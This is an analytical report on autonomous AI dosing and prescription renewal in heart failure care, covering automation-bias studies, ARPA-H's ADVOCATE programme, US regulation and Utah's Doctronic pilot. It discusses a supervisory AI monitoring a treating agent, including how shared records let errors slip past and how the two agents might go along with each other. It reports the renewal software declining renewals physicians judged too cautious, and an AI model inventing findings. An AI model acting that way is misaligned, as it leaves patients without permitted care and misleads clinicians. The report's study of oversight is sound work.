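Patients' views may differ from clinicians'. In *Qualitative Analysis of a Remote Monitoring Intervention for Managing Heart Failure*, patients valued a programme of monitoring and reminders and felt it helped them, although it did not reduce readmissions or deaths. Some clinicians felt its alerts gave them too much responsibility and that patients should take more, and some patients agreed. The programme did not let software change patients' drugs, so the interviews do not show whether patients would accept that.

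### Accepting wrong advice

In the experiment closest to heart failure care, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 US clinicians to treat written cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were heart failure, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition), and a patient could have more than one.

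Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI. Some were randomly assigned to see every AI prediction. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The results below are for conditions where the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
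| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In heart failure, that could leave a patient without a diuretic they need. Missed treatment rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, compared with 13 among the others, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

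The prescribers preferred to see only the data in unfamiliar cases, but this result suggests that what clinicians want to see may not help them decide well. However, Jabbour and colleagues withheld only some of the predictions for each patient, and a system that left the whole case to the clinician might have a different effect. The cases without AI also always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

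Training does not seem to remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from Pakistan, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and its average diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the loss came entirely from those three cases, it was about 28 points in each. But the comparison group had correct AI advice rather than none, so part of the gap is the benefit of good advice.

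Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A pharmacist who has approved hundreds of sound lisinopril orders has much stronger grounds for trust than these radiologists had after ten correct suggestions.

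The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra work. Clinicians may face a similar difference in effort, since approving a dose may take one click while questioning it may mean ringing the patient.

In these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a usable prescribing system would be. If one order in 100 were wrong, a pharmacist approving 40 a day would see a wrong one every two or three days. Fewer errors should mean less harm overall, but each remaining error may be harder to notice.

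Warnings may help physicians judge AI recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT recommendations, half of which were wrong. Physicians who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating from three other models scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be as small as 1.4 points.

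AI advice can also improve a cardiologist's work overall. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) randomised nine general cardiologists to assess past cases of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, with or without help from AMIE, an experimental Google system. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AI found significant errors in 13.1% of those made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. AMIE sometimes invented findings, but it often corrected itself when a cardiologist challenged it. However, the cardiologists were using AI to make their own assessments, which takes more thought than approving a finished order.

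*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference in ordinary practice between the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the physicians were still writing their own notes. Clinicians' confidence that they think independently is weaker evidence. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German general practice trainees interviewed insisted that the physician decides, but three recalled a case in which AI risked influencing them strongly.

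### Overridden alerts

The opposite failure is to dismiss correct advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,243 alerts in 15 US primary care clinics. An alert appeared when a doctor opened the record of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It offered a prepared order for a new drug or a higher dose, so the doctor's role was much like prior approval. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and put off another 14.6% until the next visit.

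The doctors' stated reasons for overriding alerts suggest something other than alert fatigue, though Kim and colleagues cite override rates of up to 59.6% as evidence of it. Most often, the doctors said they would repeat the measurement, review the record or talk to the patient, which makes sense for an alert that appears at the start of a visit. Some wrote that the patient had already had angioedema on an ACE inhibitor or had excellent readings at home. Software that acted alone on the same information might have prescribed for these patients. Still, some doctors may have picked a reason from the list only because it was the quickest way to close the alert.

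The alerts seem to have worked despite the overrides. Doctors placed orders in line with the recommendations in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% when they did not see the alerts, and blood pressure fell further. But four prescriptions appear to have been mistakes. One patient found losartan on a medication list without ever having taken it, and the doctor suspected a misunderstanding. The researchers found these mistakes only by checking orders that doctors had later cancelled as errors, so there may have been others. The four cases are direct but limited evidence from hypertension care that approval can become a formality.

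*Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* describes a randomised trial of alerts about drug classes missing from heart failure patients' treatment. Within 30 days, 25.7% of patients whose clinicians saw the alerts were taking more of the recommended classes, compared with 18.7% of patients whose clinicians did not see them. The difference is about one extra patient in every 14, and nearly three-quarters of patients in the alert group were taking no more of the recommended classes within the month.

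Override rates outside cardiology vary widely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that they can exceed 90% for medication alerts. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians received warnings about ibuprofen-like painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process these drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% when the patient had not. This difference looks more like judgement than alert fatigue, though earlier tolerance does not guarantee that the next prescription is safe.

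An override rate alone therefore cannot measure alert fatigue. A better test would follow the same clinicians and check whether they dismiss a larger share of important alerts as they receive more alerts overall, including those from other systems. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a trial in acute heart failure, doctors who received an alert about enrolling a patient also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts that day.

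### Taking over unfamiliar cases

If software makes the routine dose changes, clinicians will get less practice at them. Physicians interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* raised loss of skill as a risk, but the study did not measure it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their centres introduced AI. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from adjusting drugs. Clinicians can look up the dose steps for lisinopril, but they may need to have treated many typical patients to recognise an unusual one.

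Better software could make both kinds of oversight harder. If nearly every order is right, clinicians can start approving them out of habit, and if the software handles nearly every patient alone, clinicians see only the difficult ones. There is little evidence for this in cardiovascular care. Samal and colleagues found a few mistaken approvals, and Jabbour and colleagues found more missed treatment when the AI withheld its view. The idea that a long run of correct advice weakens scrutiny comes from work such as the mammography experiment, and the idea that clinicians lose skills comes from work on colonoscopy. Applying either idea to dose changes at home is an inference.

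The clinician who takes over may also not know the patient. The TIM-HF2 staff called patients every month, so they had some background when a reading looked wrong. Under alert-only oversight, the software could make several dose changes for the 58-year-old before a potassium result of 5.7 mmol/L triggered an alert to a nurse who had never spoken to her. The nurse would have to find out what the software had changed, whether the result was reliable and whether the patient was taking ibuprofen.

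Clinicians would also need that time for other alerts. In *Mobile Phone-Based Telemonitoring for Heart Failure Management*, a trial with 50 monitored patients, a cardiologist who covered for a colleague for three weeks received 311 alerts, or about 15 a day.

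## Designs for oversight and alerting

### The ADVOCATE programme

ADVOCATE is a US government programme to build an AI agent that treats people with heart failure between clinic visits and brings in clinicians when needed. In September 2026 ARPA-H named six teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first of four years, out of a total budget of $62.7 million. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc are each developing an agent that deals directly with patients. Stanford University is developing a supervisory agent, a second AI system that checks the treating agent's decisions. Kaiser Permanente and Duke University will introduce the agents into clinics, and DCRI, Duke's clinical research institute, plans to test both the supervisory agent and the treating agents. The three companies have 24 months from the award to apply for FDA authorisation.

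Under ARPA-H's ADVOCATE program, a clinician would prescribe an AI agent to a patient, and the agent could then change the patient's drugs. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page lists medications, appointments, diet and exercise among the things the agent should adjust autonomously. The call for proposals, ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), states that the supervisory agent is meant to move past "the current paradigm where providers need to review and approve model outputs". That would replace prior approval with something close to alert-only oversight.

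ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* also tells applicants that "more automation is preferred" for both kinds of agent. In *ARPA-H’s ADVOCATE Program*, a consultancy's summary of the amended call, Apadula reports that a high degree of automation became a primary criterion for judging these proposals. Health systems, however, have to set limits on the agents and require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. Developers therefore have a reason to design for few handovers before anyone knows how few are safe, and health systems have to correct for this later.

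The programme covers less than its name suggests. When ARPA-H launched it in January, it included people with a previous heart attack, but the amendment narrowed the patient-facing agent to heart failure, with either reduced or preserved ejection fraction. Hypertension is included only as part of a heart failure patient's care. The 58-year-old on lisinopril would not qualify, nor would most patients whose treatment is easiest to automate.

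ARPA-H bases its case on access to care. It says more than 200,000 Americans die each year from preventable effects of cardiovascular disease, nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and care depends too much on scarce specialist visits. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, agrees that AI could help physicians reach more patients. But he objects to autonomous AI delivering heart care "without clear physician oversight", because the care is complex and mistakes can be life-threatening, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* notes that physicians' groups want physicians to stay central to oversight.

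Since most undertreated patients live in counties that have cardiologists, the shortage of appointments is a better reason to try automation than the lack of cardiologists in other counties. Whyte's objection is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as clear oversight. ARPA-H could reply that its agents will work with a clinical team and call on it when needed. The disagreement is over whether a clinician who hears about a patient only after an alert is overseeing that patient's treatment.

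### Where each system makes its drug decisions

Neither Atman nor Updoc gives its large language model authority over clinical decisions. Atman Health's language model reads records and talks to patients by telephone and chat, while a rules engine makes the clinical decisions. The engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles, and it checks for reasons not to use a drug before proposing one. For each recommendation, it records the logic, the evidence and a hazard rating under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing risk in medical devices. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, argues that a physician must be able to ask what the system checked and whether it gets the same answer every time.

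Updoc's rules seem to work more like a gate. According to ARPA-H, a rules system built by clinicians checks every proposed action against approved protocols before it takes effect. The rules can block a forbidden dose, but they may still allow a permitted dose that is second-best, such as more bisoprolol for a patient who mainly lacks spironolactone. They also can't catch cases where the rest of the system fails to propose a change that the patient needs.

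In Atman's design, the rules engine still depends on the facts the language model records. Suppose a patient says, "I've been off the water tablets since my stomach went." If the model records a stomach upset but misses that he has stopped his diuretic, the engine will consistently apply its rules to incorrect facts. To reduce this risk, the system could read the facts back to the patient for confirmation and take potassium results and doses directly from laboratory and pharmacy data. It could also treat a missing fact as unknown and not raise a dose until someone supplies it.

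The number of rules does not indicate their quality, since a single wrong target left patients undertreated in the two older European trials of home readings.

Tempus, which will receive up to $9.5 million, plans instead to extend Olivia, its existing patient app, with continuous monitoring of health records and data from home heart-rate monitors. The software will run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change in the patient's health. This concentrates effort on patients whose condition is changing, but a patient can be stable and badly treated. A man who has taken a quarter of his target dose for two years, with steady readings, might never trigger the deeper analysis. The adaptive thresholds in the Sentinel test had the same weakness. Scheduled reviews would cover that gap. Tempus did not mention a separate rules engine in its announcement, so it is unclear what would stop an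 unsafe dose before it reached the supervisory agent.

### A second AI as supervisor

ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to monitor what the patient tells the treating agent and what the treating agent does. The supervisory agent should weigh the risks of acting and not acting, then either allow the action or send it to a clinician. If the treating agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory agent should stop it and switch it to a safe mode.

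Stanford plans to do this in three stages that use progressively more computing power:

1. An outlier filter looks for unusual decisions, which might include a dose far above what similar patients take.
2. Rule-based screening looks for breaches of explicit rules, such as starting spironolactone when potassium is already 5.7 mmol/L.
3. An auditing agent researches the case in depth and gives a reason for each claim that a person can inspect.

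A system can run simple checks on every decision and reserve the more resource-intensive audit for doubtful ones. But a wrong decision can look ordinary. For example, raising lisinopril from 10 to 20 mg in a patient with normal blood tests is neither unusual nor against the rules, so the increase could pass the first two stages without an audit even if it is wrong because the patient has started ibuprofen.

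The audit may also clash with the programme's speed targets. ARPA-H wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, whereas Sentinel typically took about a minute and a half to process a single reading. A thorough audit would probably have to run after the action or delay it. A two-minute delay does no harm when the patient will collect the tablets the next day, so ARPA-H could reasonably relax this target for drug changes.

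Adding a supervisor reduces harm only if it catches the errors that the treating agent makes:

P(error reaches patient) = P(agent errs) × P(supervisor misses the error, given that the agent erred)

ARPA-H's second-year targets are a serious error rate below 3% for the treating agent and a success rate above 95% for the supervisor in judging the agent's accuracy. If both systems just meet their targets, the 3% applies to treatment decisions, and the supervisor is right 95% of the time about good and bad decisions alike, then 30 of every 1,000 decisions would contain a serious error. The supervisor would catch 28 or 29 of these and miss one or two. It would also hold up about 49 sound decisions. Clinicians would therefore have a manageable workload of about 77 cases to review, more than a third of them real errors.

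Now suppose that 10 of the 30 errors come from something missing from the record, such as the ibuprofen. Both systems read the same record, so the supervisor misses all 10. It catches 19 of the other 20, so 11 errors reach patients, about seven times as many as before. The supervisor could still score 95% in a test that relied on the same record.

ARPA-H recognises part of this problem and requires the two agents to be developed separately, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", meaning here that one system goes along with the other. But in the same call it asks the teams to pool their access to data, supplies them with records from the same health systems, and excludes proposals to build a new foundation model (the large general model underneath an agent). Both agents could therefore be built on the same commercial model and learn from the same incomplete records. Both will also learn from clinicians'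 feedback, so if clinicians approve too readily, both agents could learn to do the same.

A supervisor with a different underlying model would share fewer errors with the agent it checks, and one with its own source of facts would share fewer still. It could, for example, check pharmacy records or ask the patient separately about painkillers. Developers could also plant known errors, including some that cannot be detected from the record, and count how often both agents miss the same one. Haider Warraich, who manages the programme, expects the supervisor to be the harder of the two agents to build.

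### Acting alone, acting by default or waiting

Singh and colleagues propose a scheme for deciding which actions need a clinician. Before each action, the software checks its own confidence, whether the patient resembles those in its training data, and whether the action exceeds a risk limit that people have set. It also enforces fixed rules about consent and how often it may contact the patient. It then takes one of three routes:

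| Route | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | Operational actions with low risk and high confidence, in a typical patient | Booking a visit; sending a refill reminder |
| Act by default | Clinical actions near the risk limit, or moderate confidence | A standard dose increase that guidelines support |
| Wait for a clinician | High risk, low confidence or an unusual patient | Starting a new drug; going against the patient's stated wishes |

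The check for unusual patients is a useful addition to a confidence threshold. A patient who has gone too long without improving also moves up the clinician's queue.

The proposal is less clear about how autonomy should grow. Singh and colleagues expect decisions to move towards the "act alone" route as the software builds a good record, with a growing share of clinical actions taken alone. But their definition limits that route to operational actions, so a dose increase could never qualify. They acknowledge that the conditions for moving decisions between routes still need formal work, and the scheme remains untested.

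Acting by default is the riskiest part of the scheme. The software notifies the doctor that it will raise the dose, and goes ahead if the doctor does not respond within a set time. A doctor who does not respond may have read the message and agreed, but may also be on holiday, have 60 other messages or never have received this one, as happened with many alarms in OptiLink HF.

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 dose increases, 20 of them wrong. Clinicians open 700 proposals before the deadline and catch half of the wrong ones they see. The other 300 get no response:

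| | Prior approval | Silence counts as consent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong increases that take effect | 7 | 13 |
| Correct increases left waiting | 294 | 0 |

Treating silence as consent lets through six more errors and spares 294 patients a delay. That could be a good trade for amlodipine, since leg swelling is usually the worst result and undertreatment is harmful, but a bad one for spironolactone. The calculation also assumes that silence is random, but clinicians are most likely to be silent at weekends and in busy weeks, when they are also slowest to notice that a patient has become ill.

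With a deadline, a new prescription might also go out before a doctor who has doubts has repeated a measurement or talked to the patient, as many doctors in the study by Samal and colleagues wanted to do.

Careful review takes time, which gives clinicians a reason not to respond. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, asked three physicians to review 24 reports drafted by AI. The physicians changed only about 8% of the content but reported no clear time savings over writing the reports themselves, because they felt responsible for checking everything. The pilot was very small, and the reports were not prescriptions. If the same holds for dose changes, approving them by default would save time mainly for doctors who do not review them.

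Letting a change go ahead when nobody replies is defensible only if the system could safely make that change without asking anyone. The clinician can object during the waiting period, but safety does not depend on it. The waiting period should start when the message reaches a named person who is on duty, and any new symptom, abnormal reading or cancelled test should stop it. If nobody replies, the record should show "no response", never "approved". After one unanswered increase, the system should wait for a person to respond before proposing another. These conditions are matters of judgement, and nobody has compared them in a trial.

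### An alert specification

An alert needs an owner, a deadline and a plan for when the owner does not answer. The table gives an example specification for patients with heart failure whose doses the system can raise. The physicians responsible for a service would have to set their own values.

| Trigger | Severity | Response time | Named responder | Backup if nobody answers | What the system does meanwhile |
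|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, fainting, breathlessness at rest, or swelling of the face or throat | Emergency | At once | Emergency services; on-call physician informed | A staffed call centre rings the patient after 5 minutes | Tells the patient to call an ambulance; stops all dose changes |
| Potassium of 6.0 mmol/L or more | Emergency | 30 minutes | On-call physician | Second physician at 15 minutes; at 30, the system sends the patient to an emergency department | Tells the patient to take no more potassium-raising drugs until the call |
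| Potassium of 5.6 to 5.9 | Urgent | 4 hours | On-call physician | Second physician at 2 hours; at 4, urgent care | Holds the next dose of drugs on a list agreed beforehand; books a repeat test |
| Systolic pressure below 90 on two readings, with dizziness | Urgent | 1 hour | On-call nurse | On-call physician at 30 minutes; at 1 hour, urgent care | Asks about fainting, vomiting and diarrhoea; holds drugs on the agreed list |
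| Weight gain of 2 kg in three days, or worsening breathlessness on exertion | Soon | Same day | Heart failure nurse | On-call physician | Pauses beta blocker increases; asks for a repeat weight |
| No readings for two days, or for one day in the two weeks after a dose change | Soon | 24 hours | Heart failure nurse | A relative the patient has named, then a home visit | Sends a reminder; stops increases |
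| Blood test three days overdue | Soon | Next working day | Heart failure nurse | The patient's own physician | Rebooks the test; stops increases; asks the physician whether to return to the old dose |
| Device fault or implausible reading | Routine | Next working day | Technical support | Nurse, who arranges manual readings | Excludes the reading; asks for another; makes no change based on that device |
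| Patient has not received a changed drug | Soon | Same day | Pharmacist | Heart failure nurse | Treats the old dose as current; checks that the patient still has tablets |
| Another prescriber orders a conflicting drug | Urgent | 4 hours | Pharmacist | On-call physician | Blocks its own pending orders; asks which tablets the patient is taking |
| The treating or supervisory agent stops working | Urgent | 30 minutes | Technical lead and on-call nurse | Clinical director | Returns to prior approval; lists patients with recent dose changes for staff to ring |

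Undelivered drugs need an alert because they can lead the system to make dosing errors. If a patient never collected the stronger tablets, an unchanged blood pressure does not show whether the new dose works, and software that counted the tablets as taken might raise the dose again.

Missing readings are harder to handle. Zhang and colleagues' system marks a case as urgent whenever a patient misses an essential task, such as a daily blood pressure check, regardless of the other data. This is cautious but would overwhelm a large service. If 1,000 patients each sent readings on 90% of days, staff would get about 100 urgent alerts a day from missed readings alone. The specification above therefore allows a longer gap in readings when a patient is stable and a shorter one after a dose change.

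The requirements behind these designs have uneven support:

| Requirement | Rests on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No increase if systolic pressure is below 95, pulse below 55 or potassium above 5.0 | Evidence | STRONG-HF used these limits, although it tested its protocol only as a whole |
| Blood tests after dose changes | Evidence, indirectly | STRONG-HF included them and guidelines call for them |
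| Contacting patients whose readings stop | Evidence, indirectly | TIM-HF2 staff did this within 24 hours, as one part of a successful service |
| Clinicians available day and night | Mixed evidence | TIM-HF2 and TIM-HF both had this cover, but only TIM-HF2 found a benefit |
| Confirming that alerts arrive | Evidence of the problem | OptiLink HF lost many alarms; it did not test a remedy |
| Alert thresholds, deadlines and backups | Judgement | Trials have used different thresholds without comparing them |
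| Drug decisions in a rules engine | Judgement | Trials support fixed protocols but did not compare them with language models |
| A supervisory agent | Judgement | ADVOCATE has yet to test one with patients |

### Staffing and fallback

Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week. At 40 hours each, that requires 4.2 full-time people, or about five allowing for holidays and sickness. TIM-HF2 had one full-time clinician for every 85 monitored patients, plus on-call physicians at night. A rural clinic with 200 heart failure patients could not afford to staff its own post around the clock and would have to share night cover with other clinics.

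A shared on-call physician will rarely know the patient, so the alert should include a short history: every dose change in the past month and the reason for it, the latest blood results beside the previous ones, and what the patient has reported. It should also name the patient's usual clinician.

The service also has to send abnormal laboratory results to the person on duty. A laboratory usually sends a result to whoever ordered the test, so if software placed the order under a doctor's name, a dangerous result on a Saturday may go to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday.

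Every dose increase creates future work, because some patients will have side effects. If staff start missing deadlines, the system should stop increasing doses until they catch up. It could also time increases so that the blood tests fall early in the week. Managers can send test alerts at night and at weekends to check whether anyone answers. Sending a few a month would take little effort and would reveal a wrong telephone number before a patient depended on it.

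### A weekend case

A hypothetical 71-year-old man with an ejection fraction of 30% takes spironolactone, bisoprolol, dapagliflozin and half the target dose of sacubitril with valsartan. His blood pressure averages 114/70, his pulse is 62 and his last potassium was 4.7.

On Monday the rules engine finds that he is within the STRONG-HF limits. The software asks whether he has missed any tablets, taken painkillers or used salt substitutes, many of which contain potassium, and he says he has not. The supervisory agent finds no conflict. The operating limits allow the system to raise the dose of a drug he already tolerates without prior approval, so it doubles his sacubitril with valsartan. He collects the tablets on Tuesday and starts them on Wednesday. The system books a blood test for a week after that first dose. A test timed from the prescription would be too early if he had collected the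 tablets late.

The following Tuesday he cancels the test by text message because he has "a bug". The software moves it to Friday. Under Singh and colleagues' scheme, rebooking a test is an operational action that software can take alone. But the message also contained clinical information, because a bug can cause diarrhoea. Diarrhoea can dehydrate a patient on these drugs, which lowers his blood pressure and strains his kidneys, and failing kidneys retain potassium. A better system would ask why he was cancelling and send any report of illness to a nurse that day, but this one does neither.

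At 8:10 on Saturday morning, the patient's blood pressure is 86/52, and a repeat reading is 84/50. He says he feels dizzy when he stands and has had diarrhoea for four days. The system sends an urgent alert to the on-call nurse and tells the patient to sit down. It also tells him to hold his morning doses of sacubitril with valsartan, spironolactone and dapagliflozin, which his physician had put on the agreed list of drugs the system can tell him to hold. Bisoprolol is not on the list because stopping a beta blocker suddenly can be dangerous, so a clinician must decide whether to hold it.

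The nurse is busy and does not answer, so the alert goes to the on-call physician at 8:40. The patient's blood results from Friday arrive at 8:50 and show that his potassium is 6.2 and his creatinine has doubled. The system adds these results to the open alert and raises it to an emergency, so the physician sees all the signs of deterioration together.

She rings him at 9:00. A high potassium result can be false if blood cells break open in the sample tube, but his diarrhoea, low blood pressure and high creatinine suggest this one is real. She calls an ambulance to take him to an emergency department for a heart tracing and a repeat test. If she had not answered by 9:05, the alert would have gone to a second physician. At 9:20 the system would have told the patient to go to the emergency department and sent his history ahead. The system should be able to do this without approval, because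 an unnecessary visit would take a day of his time and an untreated potassium of 6.2 could kill him.

An increase that took effect by default would have been especially dangerous here. If the software had proposed another change on Friday with a 48-hour deadline, and nothing had cancelled it, the new prescription would have gone out on Sunday while he was in hospital.

On Monday his usual team takes over. The system makes no further changes to his drugs without prior approval, and a named clinician decides by a set date which of the held drugs to restart. Without that date, he could stay off drugs that were prolonging his life for months, and no alert would fire if his potassium stayed normal and his blood pressure stayed good.

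## Who may authorise a system to change prescriptions

In the weekend case, the system doubled a dose of sacubitril with valsartan without asking a clinician. No product appears to have authorisation to do that in the United States. LaRocco and colleagues report that the FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service when they wrote in 2026. They know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, which involved a drug for a complication of transplants and let physicians veto the prescriptions.

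A US developer has to satisfy both the FDA and the states, which license the people who prescribe.

### When software counts as a medical device

Under a 2016 federal law, the FDA does not regulate some software that advises health professionals, provided the professional can review the reasons for the advice and does not have to rely mainly on the software. A program that shows a doctor the 58-year-old's average of 137/84 and the guideline behind a suggested 20 mg of lisinopril could qualify, but one that sends the prescription itself could not, because it replaces the doctor's decision. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, and LaRocco and colleagues interpret the new version to mean that the FDA regulates autonomous agents.

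The FDA normally reviews such a device before sale, but it has published little about how it would judge an autonomous one. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency acknowledged a range of decision-making roles but still assumed that a person interprets the output and makes the clinical decision.

Developers who need to update their software after release can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. Once the FDA authorises it, the developer can make those changes without a new application. The plan might cover a new potassium limit after a guideline revision, or a retrained model that passes the same tests. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a move from prior approval to alert-only oversight would probably need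 a new application.

In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO, a pilot that lets selected makers supply digital health devices before the agency has authorised them, while they collect data on safety and effectiveness. Empirical Health, a company that develops AI for heart health, expects up to ten makers in each of four clinical areas, according to its blog post *The government wants AI doctors*. The FDA has chosen not to enforce its usual requirements for devices in the pilot, without first finding them safe and effective. The pilot concerns only device law, so it does not settle whether a device may prescribe.

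### When software counts as a prescriber

Federal law requires a "practitioner licensed by law" to authorise a prescription or refill. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, argues in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that the plain meaning of this phrase is a licensed human. A state can waive its own licensing rules but not this federal requirement.

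The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would change the federal definition of a practitioner so that AI could qualify if state law authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the AI. The bill requires both conditions, although LaRocco and colleagues describe them as alternatives. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to its Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

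Simple dose changes may not need a new law. In TASMINH2, the GP authorised two steps in advance and the patient decided when to take them. With an insulin pump, a clinician prescribes the insulin and the software sets each dose. A doctor could similarly prescribe 10 mg of lisinopril, to rise to 20 mg when a named device detects that specified conditions are met. The doctor would arguably remain the prescriber, but the software would still be a medical device, and state pharmacy rules might not permit such an order. Under such an order, the software could not choose a drug that the doctor had not selected.

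### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah has tested the limits of prescribing law by letting software renew prescriptions. In October 2025 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. The pilot launched publicly in January 2026. The office published the signed contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract covers 192 drugs, including lisinopril, amlodipine, furosemide, spironolactone, bisoprolol and sacubitril with valsartan. The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

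If the 58-year-old runs out of lisinopril, she verifies her identity online and photographs the label on her bottle. The software compares the label with her record in Surescripts, a prescription data network, and refers her to a physician if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has side effects, new illnesses or overdue blood tests. Her answers could reveal that she takes ibuprofen, which is also on the list of 192 drugs. If her answers fit the guidelines, the software sends the renewal to her pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI system.

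Empirical Health states that the pilot excludes drugs that need laboratory monitoring, but the signed list includes spironolactone and lisinopril, both of which need it. The contract requires the software to ask about monitoring tests but does not require it to obtain the results.

Human review decreases in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians still review every renewal, but only afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Some accounts, including the one in Technology Networks, omit the second phase and describe the system as acting without oversight of individual decisions after the first 250 patients.

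The monthly samples could easily miss rare errors. If five of 1,000 renewals in a month were harmful, a 10% sample would have about a 41% chance of including at least one of them, and a 5% sample about 23%. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that such designs make human review episodic.

The state later tightened the terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 renewals and get the office's approval before it can leave the first phase. The office also removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The first term was due to end in October 2026, and any extension would require a new decision.

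### Results of the pilot

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, seven months into the pilot, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before it went out. The published results therefore do not show how the system performs without prior approval.

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only cases the first physician had not accepted.

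The software did not renew the prescription in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those decisions too cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more renewals. The reviewing physicians worked with the company, but the state has begun an independent review.

The Doctronic contract lists agreement with physicians as a measure but sets no passing score. In a separate renewal pilot with the company Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would meet that standard.

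About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The lack of reports is only weakly reassuring, because Doctronic has to report harms it becomes aware of, but a patient with dangerously high potassium would go to a hospital, which might never tell the company.

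### Missed renewals and the objections

Doctronic's main argument is that patients go without treatment when their prescriptions run out. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medication as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable US deaths a year, and that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. He counts being unable to afford the drug as friction, so automated renewal could address only part of that 30%. But a late renewal is dangerous for some patients. For example, someone whose bisoprolol runs out on a Friday may have to stop taking the beta blocker suddenly.

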